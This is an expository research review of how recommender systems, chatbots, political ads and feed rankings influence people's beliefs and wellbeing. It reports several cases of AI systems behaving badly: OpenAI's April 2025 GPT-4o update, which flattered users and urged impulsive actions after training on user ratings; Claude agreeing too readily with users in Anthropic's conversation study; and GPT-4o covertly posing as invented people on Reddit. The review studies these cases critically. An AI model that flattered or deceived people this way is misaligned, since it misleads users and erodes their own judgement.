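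Applying the measure to real people would require a model of how their preferences change. Nobody can observe tastes directly, so the method infers them from choices, using an assumption about how tastes lead to choices. If someone starts clicking on more angry political videos, they may have come to want them, or the feed may have stopped offering much else. The inference held up well when the researchers made this assumption slightly wrong, but a learned model could still miss much of the harm. For an ordinary long-run recommender trained on simulated behaviour, the learned model estimated the sum of the three scores at 7.17, but the true figure was 3.36. It still ranked that recommender well below the one trained with the extra scores. A company could therefore be more confident using such a model to compare two recommenders than to certify that either is harmless.

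The random baseline is also debatable. People's tastes drifted under random recommendations too, and there's no particular reason to think they would have wanted that drift. Their starting tastes are no better as a standard, because a recommender that kept people from ever developing new interests would score well against it.

### The GPT-4o update

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that was too agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

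The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, including some to the model's memory of users, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the ratings had probably contributed because people sometimes favour agreeable replies. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

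OpenAI's update is the closest real case to the training that Williams and colleagues simulated, but it doesn't isolate the cause. The update combined several changes, and OpenAI published no comparison between models trained with and without the ratings.

The tests before release failed in much the way one would expect from the simulation. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage and released the model because of the positive results from users.

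Neither statement breaks the effects down by type of user. OpenAI reported cases in which the model's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory increased it broadly. Nothing in the company's account suggests that the model had learned to single out vulnerable people. The flattery was widespread, which is probably why OpenAI recognised the problem within days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so a model that flattered only 2% of them would have reached 10 million people while giving everyone else little reason to complain.

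### Four weeks with a chatbot

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) at MIT and OpenAI ran a longer experiment. They asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use with harmful consequences.

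People used the chatbot for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, but individual averages ranged from 1 minute to almost 28. Those who talked longest ended the month lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot, and spent less time with others, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. This is only a correlation, because the researchers didn't assign how long people talked. Someone whose relationship broke down in the second week, for example, might have become lonelier and turned to the chatbot more as a result.

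The comparison between voice and text is firmer because people were randomly assigned to one or the other. Voice led people to talk longer, for 5.6 minutes a day with the neutral version and 6.2 with the expressive one, compared with 4.4 for text. Among people with similar usage, those with a voice chatbot ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent, by no more than about 0.1 on scales running from 1 to 4 or 1 to 5. But this comparison leaves out any harm that voice does by keeping people talking longer. And since everyone in the trial used a chatbot, the trial can't show whether using one makes people lonelier than having none.

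The effects may have differed between people. Among those who scored high on dependence at the first measurement, people given the expressive voice ended with lower scores than people given text. The evidence is limited because the researchers first measured dependence after a week of use, when the chatbots might already have affected the groups differently.

Fang and colleagues also ran exploratory analyses of the traits people brought with them. Those who had used companion chatbots before, such as Character.ai, ended more dependent on ChatGPT, and those who became attached to others more easily ended lonelier. People who trusted the chatbot more were also more dependent, but the researchers measured trust at the end, so it could be a result of dependence. Such traits may help predict who will be doing badly after a month, but they don't show whom the chatbot harmed, since a person who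 attaches easily might have become lonelier anyway.

### Where the risk falls in real conversations

Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, looked for harmful influence in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) had language models check 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for three risks: that the conversation would distort someone's picture of reality, replace their moral judgement with the chatbot's, or lead them to hand over decisions that ought to reflect their own values. They call this "disempowerment potential" because researchers can rarely tell from a transcript what the person truly values or what they did next.

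Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of some kind were concentrated in certain subjects. They appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those on health or on society and culture, and less than 1% of those on software development, which accounted for around 40% of all use.

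The risk was also higher when users seemed vulnerable, emotionally attached to the chatbot, dependent on it or tended to treat it as an authority. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. These are correlations, and they may arise partly because people in distress ask about different things. The same language model rated both the person's vulnerability and the risk, so a tendency to interpret some transcripts pessimistically could raise both ratings.

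Rates this low are sensitive to classification errors. If the classifier wrongly rated one in every 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, about two-thirds of the severe cases of reality distortion would be errors. Sharma and colleagues found that over 95% of its ratings were within one level of human ratings, but the scale has only four levels, so the classifier could still confuse moderate cases with severe ones. They caution against treating the results as precise estimates.

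The figures are also rates per conversation, so they don't show how many people are affected. Suppose everyone has 20 conversations a month. If the severe cases of reality distortion were spread evenly across users, about 1.5% of people would have at least one in a given month. If the cases all came from people who had them often, they would affect far fewer people but probably do each of them more harm. The researchers couldn't follow anyone from one conversation to the next, so they can't say which is closer to the truth.

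Much of the influence began with users asking Claude to confirm their suspicions, judge their partners or write their messages. When Claude went wrong, it was usually by agreeing too readily and seldom by inventing facts. Some users later acted on false beliefs, or sent messages Claude had written and regretted it. The study doesn't show that Claude had learned to treat vulnerable people worse than others who made the same request, because it didn't compare how Claude replied to matched requests from both groups.

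It does provide evidence about the simulated experiment's assumption that some people approve of harmful replies. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, the share of thumbs-up ratings was above average for conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, and for those in which people appeared to have adopted false beliefs. It was below average when there were signs that people had acted against their own values, probably because those signs often included regret. Users chose whether to rate conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful reply to the same message.

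Whether such ratings change a chatbot depends on how the company uses them. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models, which score possible replies during training and so influence what a chatbot learns. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used the preference model's scores to select among them. This barely changed the rate of disempowering replies. The preference model had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, and it did not favour disempowering ones as users apparently did. But its scores did not reduce the rate of such replies much either, so a company that added raw user ratings to its training could not count on a model like this one to offset them.

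## Advertising campaigns and social media feeds

Someone who opens a chatbot has already decided to give it some attention, but an advertiser has to reach people who are busy with something else, often while competitors are trying to reach them too. A campaign's effect on a population therefore depends on both how many people notice it and how they respond.

### Eight months of ads

The largest experiment on this took place during the 2020 US presidential election. In *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*, Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of an entire advertising campaign by Acronym, a left-leaning non-profit. Acronym spent $8.9 million over eight months to turn people against Donald Trump and towards Joe Biden in five closely contested states. It ran 536 ads on Facebook, Instagram and the advertising network Outbrain, many of them news articles that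 it paid to promote.

Acronym aimed the ads at voters whom statistical models rated in the middle for both support for Trump and likelihood of voting. It withheld the ads from a randomly chosen control group. The researchers checked public records to see who had voted. Their analysis covers 1,711,547 people in the targeted group and 287,735 in the control group. It leaves out anyone over 55 because Acronym lost some of its records, and the surviving list was complete only for younger voters.

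Turnout was 54.6% in both groups. After statistical adjustment, the average effect was −0.06 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.30 to +0.17. But voting records don't show whom a person voted for, so the experiment couldn't measure vote choice, which Acronym most wanted to change.

### Opposite effects that help one candidate

The researchers also compared voters by their Trump support score, a model's estimate, from 0 to 100, of how likely each person was to support him.

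| Trump support score | Effect on turnout | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30–40 (leaning to Biden) | +0.4 pp | 0.2 |
| 40–50 | −0.2 pp | 0.2 |
| 50–60 | −0.1 pp | 0.3 |
| 60–70 (leaning to Trump) | −0.3 pp | 0.3 |

The gap between the two outer groups was 0.7 points, with a confidence interval from 0 to 1.4 (p = 0.036). If the estimates are right, then among 100,000 voters from each outer group, the ads bring out 400 more Biden leaners and keep 300 Trump leaners at home. Overall turnout rises by only 100 people in 200,000, or 0.05 percentage points, but Biden's margin grows by 700 votes if everyone votes the way they lean.

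The argument that variety protects a population relies on opposed responses cancelling out, which protects people only when the sender wants everyone to move the same way. Here the responses nearly cancel in the turnout figure, yet both help the sender.

But the gain is small and expensive. Acronym spent about $2.70 per eligible voter, so those 700 votes would have cost about $770 each. Many leaners vote for the other candidate. If a score of 35 means a 35% chance of backing Trump, the 400 extra voters add only 120 to Biden's margin. By the same reasoning, the 300 missing Trump leaners add 90. The cost is then roughly $2,550 per vote added to the margin, ignoring any voters the ads persuaded to switch candidates. Aggarwal and colleagues also conclude that digital ads are a costly way to influence turnout, and consider it implausible that Russia's $150,000 of Facebook ads in 2016 changed turnout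 enough to affect the result.

Even these small effects are uncertain. The estimate for Trump leaners is only about one standard error from zero, so the ads may have mobilised Biden leaners and had no effect on Trump leaners. The researchers had planned to compare voters by registered party, but lacked that information for 72% of them. They added the comparison by Trump support after seeing data on early voting, though before seeing final turnout. They also compared voters by age, race, gender, party and the closeness of the state, so one significant result could be due to chance. The direction of the effects does fit an older theory that attacks on a candidate discourage that candidate's own supporters from voting.

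### A single potato chip

The small effects were consistent with earlier evidence. In 2018, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on campaign contact in American general elections. Aggarwal and colleagues summarise the results as very small effects on how people voted, most of them indistinguishable from zero.

One pollster objected that such experiments test too small a dose, comparing them to giving one group a single potato chip and then checking its health. This objection applies less to Acronym's campaign than to most, because the people it reached saw its ads an average of 754 times each. They may still have paid the ads little attention. Only 1% of the promoted news ads led to a click, and a video counted as viewed if it played for two seconds with at least half of it on the screen.

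The effect of an ad also depends on when it is measured. Aggarwal and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which ads in a race for governor had large effects that soon faded, much as the effects of chatbot conversations fade over months. An ad could therefore seem much more effective in a survey taken the next day than in a vote cast six weeks later.

More recent research suggests that some ads had larger effects. *Digital voter suppression ads tied to lower election turnout* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study of undisclosed ads in 2016 that discouraged people from voting. People who saw the ads were less likely to vote than people who didn't. But the advertisers heavily targeted particular demographic groups instead of showing the ads at random, so the people who saw them may have been less likely to vote anyway.

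### Turning a feed's ranking on and off

People open social media feeds themselves, so a feed doesn't have to interrupt them. Most large platforms use machine learning to predict which posts each user will engage with, and rank those first. The ranking can change people's politics even if nobody at the company intends it to.

Researchers have tested the effects of feed ranking in three main ways. Guess and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta during the 2020 election and replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. Two other teams ran experiments on X without the company's help. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, turned the ranking on for some users and off for others. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*,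 kept the ranking but moved hostile political posts up or down.

| Experiment | Length | What moved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook and Instagram, ranking off | 3 months | No measurable change in political attitudes |
| X, ranking on | 7 weeks | Views on current issues became more conservative |
| X, ranking off | 7 weeks | Little change |
| X, fewer or more hostile posts | 10 days | Feelings towards the other party became warmer or colder |

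Ranking may have more political influence than the Meta result suggested. Bocconi University's *Does X’s algorithm push politics right?* calls the Meta experiment a landmark study, but switching to a chronological feed changes several things at once. On Facebook, it showed people more political and untrustworthy content but less uncivil content, and the effects of these changes may have partly offset one another. Participants had also used ranked feeds before the experiment began, and as Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* notes, such experiments couldn't show whether that earlier exposure had already shaped their views.

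The X experiment could test this, because some of its 4,965 American participants had been using the chronological feed. When the researchers switched them to the ranked feed, they became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that matter to Republicans, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to consider the investigations into Trump unacceptable. The switch had no detectable effect on which party people identified with.

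Turning the ranking off did not have the opposite effect. According to Nature Asia, the ranked feed showed people more conservative and activist posts and fewer from traditional news outlets, and people who switched to it became more likely to follow conservative activists. According to QUT, an Australian university, the chronological feed shows posts from the accounts someone follows. People who have followed those activists will therefore keep seeing their posts after the ranking is turned off.

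Gauthier and colleagues plausibly interpret this as a lasting effect of first exposure, but they turned the ranking on for one set of people and off for another. Users who had been on the chronological feed may have been unusual, and perhaps easier to influence. A stronger test would turn the ranking on for people and later turn it off for a random half of them.

During the 2024 campaign, Piccardi's team changed the feeds of 1,256 people, using a browser extension and an AI model that recognised posts with extreme partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. Such posts might advocate violence or reject any cooperation between the parties. People felt warmer towards the opposing party when they saw fewer of these posts and colder when they saw more. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that the shift was about as large as the change that normally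 occurs in the United States over three years. How long the shift lasts is still unclear.

Reordering feeds lowered partisan hostility across political affiliations, according to the University of Washington's *Study shows feed reordering can lower partisan hostility without removing posts* (2026). The extension applied the same rule to everyone and did not need to predict who would respond. So a feed can move supporters of both parties in the same direction, as single persuasive messages usually do.

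All three teams changed the feeds of a small number of people while the rest of the platform stayed the same. If a platform changed everyone's ranking, people would also write different posts, because hostile ones would gain or lose their audience. The total effect could be larger than in these experiments, or smaller if users disliked the new feed and left.

### Reaching people and moving them

Two people can end up with different opinions after a campaign because they respond differently to the same message, or because only one of them saw it. For the population as a whole:

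average effect on everyone targeted = share who pay attention × average effect on those who do

Acronym's results illustrate the first factor. Facebook could match only about 60% of the targeted voters to an account, but the comparison with the control group includes the other 40%. If the ads affected only the matched voters, the 0.7-point gap between Biden and Trump leaners would be about 1.2 points among matched voters.

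Chatbots lose much more of their effect when they have to start the conversation, because most people don't reply. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that one campaign in the 2026 midterm elections used AI chatbots to text voters, and 1.7% replied. Of those, 10% to 20% stayed engaged for an hour or more. In the expert-persuader experiments, the AI moved people by an average of 13.9 points. If everyone who replied to the campaign's texts had moved that much, the average effect across all the targeted voters would have been about 0.24 points.

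Of these voters, 98% stayed silent, but most of them never experienced AI persuasion, so their silence doesn't show how they would have responded in a conversation. Staying silent protects them only while the sender has no better way to get their attention.

A message's average effect also depends on who pays attention. Suppose half a population would move 10 points if they listened to a message and the other half wouldn't move at all. If a random 20% of the population listens, the average effect is 1 point. If the listeners all come from the persuadable half, it is 2 points, and if they all come from the other half, it is zero. A campaign chatbot's average effect on opinion could easily be near zero if the people who reply are mostly loyal supporters who enjoy talking about their candidate. Those supporters might still be the right people to reach if the campaign's goal is to increase turnout.

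### The debate after the midterms

By late 2026, AI had beaten expert persuaders in experiments, but nobody had shown a comparable effect on an election. Simon wrote in September that the main obstacles were getting people's attention and changing settled opinions. He expects these obstacles to last for the foreseeable future and to limit good uses as well as bad ones. For example, a health agency whose chatbot is very good at helping people quit smoking still has to get smokers to talk to it.

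In November, after the midterms, Tadepalli made the stronger claim that there is no evidence of AI persuasion in the real world. By his account, campaigns had spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads and acknowledged that the ads weren't very effective. Republicans accounted for about 90% of this spending and lost badly. If the ads had changed minds late in the campaign, he argued, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

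His second line of evidence is foreign influence operations. OpenAI's first report on operations that used ChatGPT described five, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Some used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

Tadepalli attributes the gap partly to attention, but he also thinks people in experiments respond more strongly than others would. Their willingness to take part suggests that they don't hold their beliefs very firmly, and they treat the AI as a trustworthy source by default. If he is right, a campaign that solved the attention problem would still fall short of the experimental results.

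The election evidence is weaker than it looks. An AI-generated ad is usually the same for everyone who sees it, so the $187 million is weak evidence about persuasion in conversations. Republicans might have lost by more without the ads. The comparison with the polls would miss any persuasion that happened before the polls were taken, because the polls would already reflect it. A four-point polling error could also easily hide a half-point effect.

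Researchers would need to randomly assign more than 300,000 voters and learn how each one voted to have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point change in vote share. Nobody has done this for campaign chatbots. The absence of visible effects is therefore strong evidence against ten-point swings but almost no evidence against half-point ones, which can still decide a close race.

The influence operations are better evidence of what motivated users can do, but the report covers only those that OpenAI caught. It also dates from 2024, so it describes what people did with much weaker models.

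*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) took a position between these views a month before Tadepalli. Linch rates current systems between an average person and an average professional at persuasion in the broad sense, which includes building relationships and capturing attention. He gives more weight to the lack of visible effects than to the experiments. But he thinks published research lags behind the newest models, and that ethical and practical limits keep researchers from seeing everything the models can do.

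His main example is an experiment that researchers in Zurich ran covertly on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit debate forum. GPT-4o posted from anonymous accounts and seems to have changed people's minds more often than 98% of ordinary users did. When OpenAI had contractors rate GPT-4o's arguments on similar topics, they reached only about the 78th percentile. In the Reddit experiment, GPT-4o posed as invented people, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, which researchers would not normally allow. The gap between the two results may come from this deception or from the different measures. The forum also avoids the attention problem, because its users come to hear opposing arguments.

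Slow adoption may also explain part of the gap. According to Tadepalli, only a few campaigns used chatbots for texting in 2026, so a large effect had few chances to appear. But campaigns may have been slow to adopt them because early results were poor, in which case weak effects would explain the slow adoption.

### Rival messages

Opposing election campaigns can cancel out each other's persuasion. Suppose two campaigns each have a chatbot that raises its candidate's share of the vote by 3 percentage points among the people who talk to it, and each chatbot reaches a different 20% of voters. Each campaign gains 0.6 points from its own chatbot and loses 0.6 to the other's, so the result doesn't change even though both chatbots worked. If only one campaign stopped using its chatbot, it would lose 0.6 points.

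This would happen even if everyone responded identically, so the protection comes from competition rather than from differences between people. That protection fails when one side has much better technology or far more reach. Competition also doesn't explain the midterms very well, because one party did nearly all the spending on AI-generated ads, although those ads still competed with ordinary ones.

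Rival messages also affect what an experiment measures. Acronym's control group saw none of its ads but still saw many from other advertisers. Spending on federal races on Facebook came to about $978 million between February and election day, and Acronym's share was 0.68%, according to the *Errata for A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*. The experiment therefore estimates the effect of adding one more campaign to a crowded election, not the combined effect of all the advertising or what Acronym could have achieved without rival ads.

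Some systems don't struggle to get people's attention and have no equal opponent. One example is an AI that controls a platform's recommendations, which Tadepalli deliberately leaves out of his argument. Campaigns can compete for a place in a feed, but only the platform decides how to rank them.

Chatbots that voters choose to consult are in a similar position. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) describes candidates who have begun to track and influence the answers these chatbots give voters. One candidate for a transit board near Denver found that chatbots seemed to have no information about his race. He arranged profiles for himself and his opponents on the election website Ballotpedia so that the site would list the race.

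A candidate can influence such answers only indirectly, by changing what the chatbot reads. The company that runs the chatbot could change the answers for all users at once. The effect would then be hard for an outside researcher to measure, because there would be no control group.
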